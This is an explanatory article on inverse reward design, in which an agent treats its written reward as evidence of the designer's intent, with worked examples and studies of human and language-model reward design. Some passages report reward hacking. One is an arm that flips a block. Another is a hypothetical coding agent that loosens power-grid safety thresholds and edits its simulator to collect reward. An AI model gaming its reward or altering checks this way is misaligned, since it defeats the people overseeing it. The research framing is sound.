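# Treating designed rewards as uncertain evidence of what the designer wanted

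## What it means to read a reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is a method for building artificial agents that treat their programmed goal as evidence of what the designer wanted. The goal is usually a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation the agent can reach. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains agents this way, the agent looks for actions that collect as much reward as possible. Designers often write these rules by hand and adjust them until the agent behaves well in a few test situations, but the agent later meets situations that nobody tested.

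*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method with a story about an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Rob then comes to lava, a kind of terrain Alice never considered. The perception system has no category for lava, so its output there is meaningless. The reward depends on that output, so it is arbitrary too, and Rob may drive straight into the lava.

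Alice set the rewards for grass and dirt correctly, but Rob trusts a number she never thought about as much as the numbers she tuned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that Rob should treat her designed reward as an observation about her true reward, which would express what she wants in every situation and which nobody ever sees. The designed reward is good evidence about which behaviour she wants in her design environments, the situations she had in mind when she wrote it, but poor evidence about anything else. An agent that ignores this difference and maximises the designed reward exactly as written is called a literal agent.

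### The basic concepts, on Alice's map

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task like Rob's. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state, and, in this case, a fixed number of steps. For Rob, the states are the cells of a map and the actions are moves in the four compass directions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "go east until the grass begins, then north". A trajectory is the sequence of cells Rob visits when following a policy.

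Features are measured properties of a trajectory. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, written w·φ, where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. Suppose Alice gives 10 points for reaching the target, −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell. A shortcut over four dirt cells and two grass cells scores 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. A detour over seven dirt cells scores 10 − 7 = 3, so Rob takes the detour, as Alice wants.

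We can add a feature that counts lava cells. Leaving lava out of the reward is the same as giving this feature a weight of 0. Alice's maps have no lava, so weights of 0 and −100 give every trajectory on them the same score. On a new map, a route over three dirt cells and one lava cell scores 7 with the first weight and −93 with the second. The literal agent uses the first weight and drives into the lava, because 7 is higher than the 3 it would get otherwise.

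Rob can use Bayesian inference to work out what to believe about the lava weight. Rob starts with a prior, which is the probability of each candidate weight before seeing the evidence. Rob then multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaled results are the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate after seeing the evidence.

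Say Rob starts with even odds on whether Alice minds grass. An Alice who minds it would write a reward like this one 80% of the time, and an Alice who doesn't would write it 10% of the time. The posterior probability that she minds grass is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. With lava nothing moves. An Alice who dreads lava and an Alice who is indifferent to it would write this reward equally often, because on lava-free maps it serves them equally well. Even odds stay even. (The percentages here are invented. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get theirs from a formula that favours rewards leading to good behaviour in the design environments.)

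The agent should keep the whole posterior, not just a best guess. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a grid in which the learner is nearly certain of the reward on every tile but one. That tile's reward has a wide prior, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After the learner updated on its evidence, a planner using the posterior mean crossed the tile, valuing that route at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean lowered the value of crossing to 2.7, and the planner took the detour.

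### The reward design problem and its inverse

To infer a designer's wishes from a reward, we need a description of how designers choose rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave one in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, with evolution as the designer. They start with an agent, a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The best reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness.

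The best reward need not resemble fitness. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because if it was too large, the agent kept drinking when it should have been eating.

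An agent can sometimes do better on its designer's objective when it is given a different reward to pursue. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limits. They varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan as it foraged for worms in a small maze. An extra reward for actions it had not tried recently helped greatly at intermediate planning depths. With eight or more steps, the agent could foresee the next meal from anywhere in the maze. The designer's own objective was then already the optimal reward, so the extra reward did not help.

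Inverse reward design keeps this framework and moves the weakness from the agent to the designer. In the version of the reward design problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, there are four ingredients:

- the true reward;
- a world model, meaning a Markov decision process with the reward left out, which stands for the design environment;
- the set of rewards the designer could write;
- a model of how the agent would behave under each of them.

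The designer tries to pick the reward whose resulting behaviour scores highest on the true reward, and roughly succeeds. Singh and colleagues treat a gap between the designed reward and the true one as a deliberate aid to a limited learner, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute it to people forgetting things.

In the inverse problem, the agent must infer the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the agent can use: the designed reward, the alternatives open to the designer, and the behaviour that a given reward would produce. The candidates for the true reward can come from a different set than the rewards the designer could write, which is useful because the designer may care about things for which she has no convenient feature.

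Reading a reward as evidence requires assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the design environment. Suppose Alice writes −100 for lava as a precaution, then tests only on lava-free maps. Applied strictly, the assumption makes Rob disregard the penalty, because a reward without it would have produced the same behaviour on those maps. That seems to waste a clear warning. The natural fix is to count lava maps among the design environments because Alice clearly had them in mind, but Rob can do this only if someone has recorded that she did.

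*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) restates the reward design problem for systems in which the designer is a language model that writes the reward as code, and an instruction takes the place of fitness. In one task, a simulated humanoid is told to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. An earlier system, Eureka, revised its rewards using only numerical statistics, and its humanoid threw the package. Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model watch recordings of the behaviour and criticise it, which produced policies that followed the instruction much better. Checking behaviour in the simulator this way makes the reward better evidence of what is wanted there, but leaves open how reliable the reward is elsewhere.

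### Observing a reward and observing behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, also infers a reward that nobody can observe directly. It uses a person's behaviour as evidence, assumes that this behaviour is at least roughly optimal, and works out which reward it would be optimal for. Inverse reward design instead uses a reward function that someone wrote down as evidence. It assumes that the behaviour this function would produce in the design environment is roughly optimal for the reward the designer wanted.

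Demonstrations and written rewards mislead in different ways. If Alice steers Rob across a lawn by hand, the recording obviously contains no evaluation of lava. A written reward returns a number for any input, including lava, and you can't tell from the number that it is meaningless. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer worked out the reward in clear weather. That reward will still produce a score for every manoeuvre in a snowstorm.

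### Why not write a better reward?

Other designers have made mistakes like Alice's, so hers may not be due to carelessness alone. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a collection of about 60 cases in which agents satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on the designed reward in a way its designer did not intend.

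A designer who sees the flipped block can rewrite the reward, and inverse reward design then takes the rewritten version as evidence. Care and testing help with failures that show up during design, but much less with what Krakovna and colleagues describe as details that never occurred to the designer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that most experienced developers now expect loopholes in most reward functions, and advises against trusting a new objective even after extensive experiments.

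Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also give a theoretical argument, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, that careful reward design cannot be enough. They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes, and prove that, under certain conditions, a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about the true one. The designer would have to identify safe outcomes and enough alternatives for when the agent cannot reach the preferred ones. In their example, a coding agent runs a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It gets this reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and editing the simulator.

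The proof makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes, or of different groups of outcomes, are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one from another. Human preferences are surely more regular than that. Still, the remedy that Marklund and colleagues suggest does not depend on the exact bound. They suggest that the agent keep revising its reward as it works and ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. An agent that takes its reward literally has no reason to do either, because it has no doubts about the reward.

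### Where the idea came from

Singh and colleagues had separated the designer's goal from the agent's reward by 2009. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward but only the human can see what it is. They showed that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its posterior over rewards. The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design as another game in this family, in which writing a reward is one way for the human to communicate.

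The 2017 paper also builds on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes formal rewards as an attempt to capture the designer's informal intent. Its running example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only the cleaning. One remedy it suggests is "reward uncertainty", which means giving the agent a prior under which random changes to its surroundings are more likely to be bad than good. This makes the agent wary of change in general. The 2017 paper instead ties the uncertainty to the environments the designer had considered, so Rob can be confident on grass and doubtful about lava.

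*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) later made the method part of a broader argument for systems that respond to uncertainty about their users' goals. In the interview that same year, Hadfield-Menell cautioned that the Bayesian inference then available could not track the right kinds of uncertainty for systems capable enough to pose a serious threat.

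### The order of work

To build an agent like this, one must first know which situations the designer looked at, which features were available, and what the designer changed while writing the reward. This history informs a designer model, an assumed probability that a person with a given true reward would write the designed reward. Combining this model with the prior gives a posterior over true rewards. Comparing the rewards that remain plausible then shows where they agree in a new environment, and so where the agent can rely on the designed reward.

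When the plausible reward functions disagree, the agent still has to act. It can plan cautiously, but a cautious agent avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, so at some point it is worth asking the designer. Further rewards, demonstrations and other evidence of her preferences can also narrow the posterior. Any error in the agent's model of the designer affects all of these steps, so someone has to check that model against how real designers behave. Similar questions arise with language models, whose developers and users write instructions, tests and graders with only some situations in mind.

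## Finding out how the reward was written

Published work rarely records what a designer was looking at while writing a reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten of them closely, usually by writing to the researchers. Only one of the ten fully described the reward, the length of a time step, the conditions that end a drive, and the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

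Researchers on eight papers explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of features, trained a car on it, watched how the car drove, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied. Weights chosen this way depend on the roads, the learning algorithm and the amount of training that the designer happened to use. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than any agent they tested while designing the reward, so even on the original task it may behave differently from what they saw.

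### Checks for a finished reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can run on a reward. One is to compare the scores of two drives that everyone would rank the same way. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher score, though one of those was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator, for instance, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, measured from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 500 points and a parked car scores zero.

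The next check is to calculate how high a risk of crashing the agent should accept under the reward. Suppose a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Driving and staying parked are then equally good when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This gives p = 0.25, so the agent should set off even if it expects to crash on almost three trips out of four. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two rewards that had passed the first check. Even under the stricter one, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

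These researchers may have kept the crash penalty low to make training easier, not because they don't mind crashes. If the penalty is high, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a better driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. Still, an agent that treats the reward as evidence has to consider that a low penalty may reflect a difficulty in training rather than what the designer wants.

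The same problem arises with reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that should help the agent learn, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. Of the ten papers they studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the reward for the outcomes the researchers wanted. One reward penalised lane changes, which is reasonable most of the time but also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

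Other checks look for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice, and for loopholes that the agent has learned to exploit. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They think the designers had probably noticed such behaviour during trial and error and adjusted the reward to prevent it. If so, the lack of loopholes is evidence mainly about the situations the designers tried.

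### Thirty experts and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) directly studied how people design rewards. They surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food and water that Singh and colleagues had used. The goal is again to avoid hunger, and the agent still cannot eat while thirsty. In this version, the agent has 200 steps and is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

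Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, while describing aloud what they were doing. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, which Booth and colleagues write in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]. The reward was supposed to work in all twelve possible layouts of the food and water. These moved to randomly chosen corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained four agents saw at most four of the layouts.

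Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the task itself. This method doesn't involve the learning algorithm, so any failure is due to the reward or the chosen discount factor. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed this test, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

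One participant submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], reasoning that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being hungry is better than being thirsty. Each judgement is sensible, but the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

We can see why with some rough arithmetic. Take the harder layout of the four-by-four grid, where the food is nine steps from the water, and suppose the agent is lucky enough to reach the food before it gets thirsty:

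- The walk to the food takes nine steps, hungry but not thirsty, and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- On average the agent then eats for nine steps before thirst arrives, which earns 9 × 1.0 = 9.
- On the step when thirst arrives, the agent has just eaten, so it gets −0.35.
- The walk back takes nine steps, hungry and thirsty, and costs 9 × 1.0 = 9.

The total is 2.35 over 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 per step, or 8.4 over the same period. Even if the agent still became thirsty on one step in ten at the water, staying would earn about 4.8. The chance of reaching the food without getting thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and a trip that fails earns even less. So the agent never leaves the water and scores zero on the actual task.

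Another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones. With food three steps away, the same arithmetic gives a lucky trip 10.85 over 16 steps, against 8 for staying at the water. With food nine steps away, the same reward gives the lucky trip 13.55 over 28 steps, against 14 for staying. An agent that knew its designer had only looked at neighbouring corners would have good reason to doubt this reward when the food was farther away. Oddly, this participant had remarked during the session that rewarding the hungry-but-not-thirsty state was a bad idea, because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food.

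Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to designers ranking how good each state is at a given moment. In their study, 83% of participants chose numbers this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. A reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of rewards, so a small positive reward that it can collect forever may outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach. This is a problem for inverse reward design, which relies on designed rewards working well at least in the design environments. Its model of the designer has to allow for rewards that express real preferences between states but may lead to terrible behaviour.

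The participants also added shaping they did not need. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward of one point for each step without hunger, yet 97% of the participants used a more elaborate reward. They each tried about four different rewards.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can work well with one learning algorithm and fail with another. They tested the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] with two standard algorithms, and over 5,000 training episodes it led to 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. They also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple learner did with each, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

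Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. By the paper's measure, 15 of them (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning they had tuned it to their own setup in a way that made it worse in other setups. One of the 22 had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 steps without hunger under DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031.

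The 68% may overstate the problem. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if any of the participant's earlier attempts did much better with any of three algorithms, run with standard settings instead of the participant's own. With several earlier attempts and three algorithms, an earlier attempt had many chances to come out ahead. The comparison of 5,196 rewards does not have this weakness and shows clearly that a reward's performance depends on the learner.

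The study covers a single small task. The participants were 17 PhD students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates, and one postdoctoral researcher. They counted as experts if they had passed one in-depth course on reinforcement learning. Professionals with more than an hour would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a real task usually has many more than four numbers to set, and no exact measure of success to check them against.

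### Comparing a reward with someone's rankings

A designer can catch some of these errors by checking whether the reward ranks behaviour the way a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which of two trajectories is better, for a number of pairs, and the designer computes which one the reward scores higher. If P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the coefficient is

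(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward and Y those that are tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In their example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than staying parked. A person would presumably rather stay parked. The reward and the person agree on five of the six pairs these four options make and disagree only on the gamble versus staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

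Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, given an "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories. Participants picked the reward that led to better learning 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human errors. Participants also chose faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant and leaves out the time needed to produce a ranking.

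Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, therefore had 11 other practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. All of them saw an expert's preferences on 15 pairs of videos and the total reward that their weights gave each video. Six of them also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true size of the difference is very uncertain. Setting the weights was hard work in both groups, with participants adjusting them 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

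The coefficient covers only the trajectories that someone has ranked. If none of them goes near lava, a reward that ignores lava can still get a perfect score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues recommend collecting trajectories that differ as much as possible, for example by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. This helps, but someone still has to think of including trajectories that go near lava.

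### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do much of this trial and error. In Eureka and similar systems, a language model receives a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code, and writes several rewards as programs. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent did best, and gives the model feedback for the next round. In one Eureka run, on a task where a robot arm presses a button, success rates across eight rewards ranged from 0% to 89%.

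What the system measures in each round affects which faults it can find. The humanoid that Lee and colleagues trained soon got the package to its target every time, but by leaning on it with its torso. A system that measured only success would have found nothing to fix. Theirs also used the videos, and it changed the reward so that moving the package earned points only while both hands were touching it. A second model's rating of how well the behaviour followed the instruction then rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1.

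*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that compares such systems under the same conditions. Two of its authors watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, in the way they would have expected. For the humanoid robots of HumanoidBench, which had to walk or crawl, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the benchmark, but the raters judged all nine unnatural.

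The reference reward, which people wrote, is also flawed, because it fails to distinguish walking from hopping backwards. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned about as much of the reference reward as the trained policies. In another test, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on its reference reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

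The exact numbers don't mean much because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The raters were much less sure what counts as natural on the robot-arm tasks, but they were highly confident in all 73 humanoid ratings, and it is hard to imagine other people mistaking the backward hopping for a normal walk.

More rounds of revision did not make the rewards more like the reference reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between them for four systems on ten robot-arm tasks. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of system and task and rose in ten, even though the agents' performance improved. The reference rewards are flawed, so a greater distance from them doesn't show that the rewards moved away from what people want. But the results suggest that a reward can become better for training without describing the goal better.

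In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested whether a more careful description of the task helps a language model write a better reward. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the model's rewards with a known true reward in pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving. Even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often led to no better agreement than no description at all. They got closer to the true reward by having the model propose features and then learning the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes.

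### What to record

Knox and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full specification of their problem, partly because writing it down may reveal mistakes. An agent that has to infer what its designer wanted needs this and more. Automated systems have an advantage here, since they can log every reward they try, whereas people have to take notes. A useful record would include:

- The environments the designer checked and what the agent did in each. For Hungry Thirsty, this means the positions of the food and water. It should also cover situations that the designer thought about but never ran, such as the lava that Alice penalised as a precaution.
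- The learning algorithm, its settings, the discount factor and the length of training, because a reward may only work with these.
- Which parts of the reward describe the goal and which are there to help the agent learn. Booth and colleagues suggest writing the reward twice, once for each purpose.
- The versions the designer rejected, and why. One participant in their study noticed that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty was putting the agent off the journey back to the water. That explains the next version far better than the new number does.
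- The known gaps, including outcomes that the designer left out and numbers that are guesses. Another participant, setting the reward for being thirsty but not hungry, said "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value". Without a note to that effect, the agent would treat this number as being as deliberate as the other three.

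## Writing down a model of the designer

To use Alice's reward as evidence, Rob needs a designer model. In the one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, a reward is more probable the better it makes the agent behave in the design environment, judged by the true reward:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)]).

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote, w\* for the true weights and M for the design environment. E[w\*·φ(ξ)] is the average true reward of the trajectories ξ that the agent would follow in M if it pursued w̃. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably Alice picks rewards that lead to good behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get a probability we divide the expression by its sum over every reward she could have written.

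We can try this on the map from earlier, where Rob can take a shortcut over four dirt cells and two grass cells or a detour over seven dirt cells. Suppose Alice can write only two rewards, with −3 or −1 for each grass cell, and Rob always takes the route with the higher score. Writing −3 produces the detour and writing −1 produces the shortcut. If Alice minds grass (a true weight of −3), the detour is worth 3 to her and the shortcut 0. If she minds it no more than dirt (a true weight of −1), the detour is still worth 3, but the shortcut is worth 4. She writes −3, and Rob starts from even odds:

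| β | Chance of writing −3 if she minds grass | Chance of writing −3 if she doesn't | Rob's new probability that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 48% | 55% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 78% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 5% | 95% |

The same written reward provides almost no evidence of what the designer wanted at β = 0.1 and strong evidence at β = 3. But no value of β makes it informative about lava, because neither route crosses any.

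### The alternatives and the environments

The result also depends on what else Alice could have written. Any grass weight below −1.5 sends Rob on the detour. Suppose she had ten rewards to choose from and nine of them produced the detour. At β = 1, Rob's probability that she minds grass would then be 56% instead of 78%, because an Alice who doesn't mind grass would still write one of those nine rewards 77% of the time. Rob usually has to guess which rewards she could have chosen from, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences.

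Rob must also know which environments Alice had in view, and she may have been thinking beyond the maps she tested. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, model this with an expert who advises a mushroom picker. The picker will visit H patches, but the expert can see only the first. The expert values a piece of advice at

(reward in the visible patch) + (H − 1) × (average reward over all possible patches).

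With H = 1, this is the standard model with a single known environment. In simulations, experts with short horizons often just named a mushroom to pick, while those with H above 2 only described what features such as colour were worth. A picker who assumed a longer horizon than the expert had in mind did worse than one who took the advice literally. Inferring the horizon along with the rewards avoided this problem but led to more cautious conclusions.

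This suggests how Rob could handle the lava penalty that Alice might write as a precaution. If he is unsure whether she was thinking of later maps as well as the ones she tested, he should still give the penalty some weight as a warning.

Marklund and colleagues go to the other extreme and assume that, for a given true reward, the designed reward does not depend on the agent's environment. This assumption might suit a reward learned in advance from people's general judgements. But on its own it gives Rob no reason to trust Alice's weights more on grass than on lava.

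### How the designer pictures the agent

In the example, Alice expected Rob to take the best-scoring route every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer expects some randomness, with the probability of each trajectory proportional to exp(its designed reward). Under this assumption, if the detour scores 3 and the shortcut scores 0, Alice would expect Rob to take the detour 95% of the time. If she divided all her weights by ten, she would expect it only 57% of the time. A perfect planner would take the detour every time in both cases, so the assumption gives the overall size of the weights a meaning it may not have had for Alice.

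Designers can also be wrong about the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches writes a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state. They argue that there may be no single reward that works both in the task as the supervisor understands it and in the real one, and that this rules out inverse reward design. Their agent would instead infer which states the supervisor expects it to visit or avoid.

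The argument seems to depend on attaching the reward to the switches, since a reward for arriving in the safe state would work whichever switch led there. Still, the example shows that the formula should use the environment as the designer believes it to be, at least if she never watches the agent, because running it once would show her which switch is which.

### What β means and how to set it

Each extra point of true reward multiplies the odds that the designer picks a written reward by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β = 1. β therefore depends on the units of reward, so if we multiply all true rewards by ten, we have to divide β by ten to describe the same person. When β = 0 the designer picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one of the best rewards available.

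Jeon and colleagues derive this kind of formula from the idea that people settle for something good enough. Suppose we know only how much true reward a designer loses on average compared with the best choice. The probability distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) has this form, and each average loss corresponds to one value of β. If Alice minds grass and has two rewards to choose from, she loses 0.14 points on average when β = 1 and 1.28 when β = 0.1.

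Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also interpret β using an approximation that speeds up the inference. Rob works out how an agent given the designed reward would behave in the design environment, then learns from this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often leave β at 1 or choose it by rule of thumb. They suggest measuring it instead, by telling a person what the reward is, asking for feedback that serves it, and finding the β that makes the answers most probable. They tried this in simulated grid worlds with four known rewards and five answers for each. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted value led to much better inferences than β = 1 and did about as well as the true value.

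Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but not written rewards. One could measure β for reward designers by giving them a task such as Hungry Thirsty, where the objective is known, and checking how well their rewards serve that objective.

If β hasn't been measured, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low value. Suppose Alice minds grass but writes −1 by mistake. At β = 1, Rob still gives a 6% chance that she minds it, but at β = 3 that chance falls to about 0.01%.

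### Written rewards as one kind of choice

Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula can describe many ways of telling a robot what one wants. They call this reward-rational choice. A person picks an option c from a set C, and each option stands for some robot behaviour:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r | c]) / Σ exp(β · E[r | c′]).

E[r | c] is the average true reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all options c′ in C. To apply the formula, we need to specify the options and the behaviour each one stands for.

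| What the person does | The options | The behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes a moving robot arm to correct it | Every push they could have given | The planned motion, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
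| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Staying put or carrying on as planned |
| Writes a reward | Every reward they could have written | What the agent would do with that reward in the design environment |

The last row gives the formula for inverse reward design. The table also helps explain why some choices reveal more than others. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal near a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot learns nothing about how much the goal matters. It does learn this from a demonstration, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

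### Designers who make other kinds of errors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes. One alternative is to assume separate errors in each weight. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers a model in which each weight has some chance of being wrong and another that adds normally distributed noise to every weight. Separate errors would fit a designer who guessed the numbers or took them from a noisy survey, but they don't fit Alice's oversight. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and Rob has no other information, he would conclude from a lava weight of 0 that the true weight is almost certainly between −3 and 3, and he would trust the lava weight as much as the grass weight.

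The noise model also doesn't account for what the weights make the agent do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven ways of combining two rewards in a simulated kitchen. In one test, both rewards led the agent to bake a cake, but one gave cake a weight of 1 and the other about 0.1. The noise model was the only method to fail, because with the settings they used it assigned a probability of about 22% to cake being undesirable.

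Other models are suited to a reward that mostly works but has loopholes, or one whose origin is unknown. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences between trajectories to find the steps that the reward scores too high, and changes the reward only for those steps. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the designed reward is sufficiently correlated with the true one, and trains the agent against the whole set of rewards that meet this condition. This method can be used without knowing how the designer worked, but it doesn't benefit from that knowledge when it is available.

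A designer who adds terms to speed up learning needs different treatment, because the rewards may contain very little information about preferences. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes a proof with an extreme case, in which the designer already knows the true reward and is teaching a learner that starts out acting at random. In the first round, the worst action gets the lowest possible reward and all the others get the highest. In the next round, the second-worst action also gets the lowest reward, and so on. Anyone who read the first round's rewards as preferences would conclude that the second-worst action was as good as the best.

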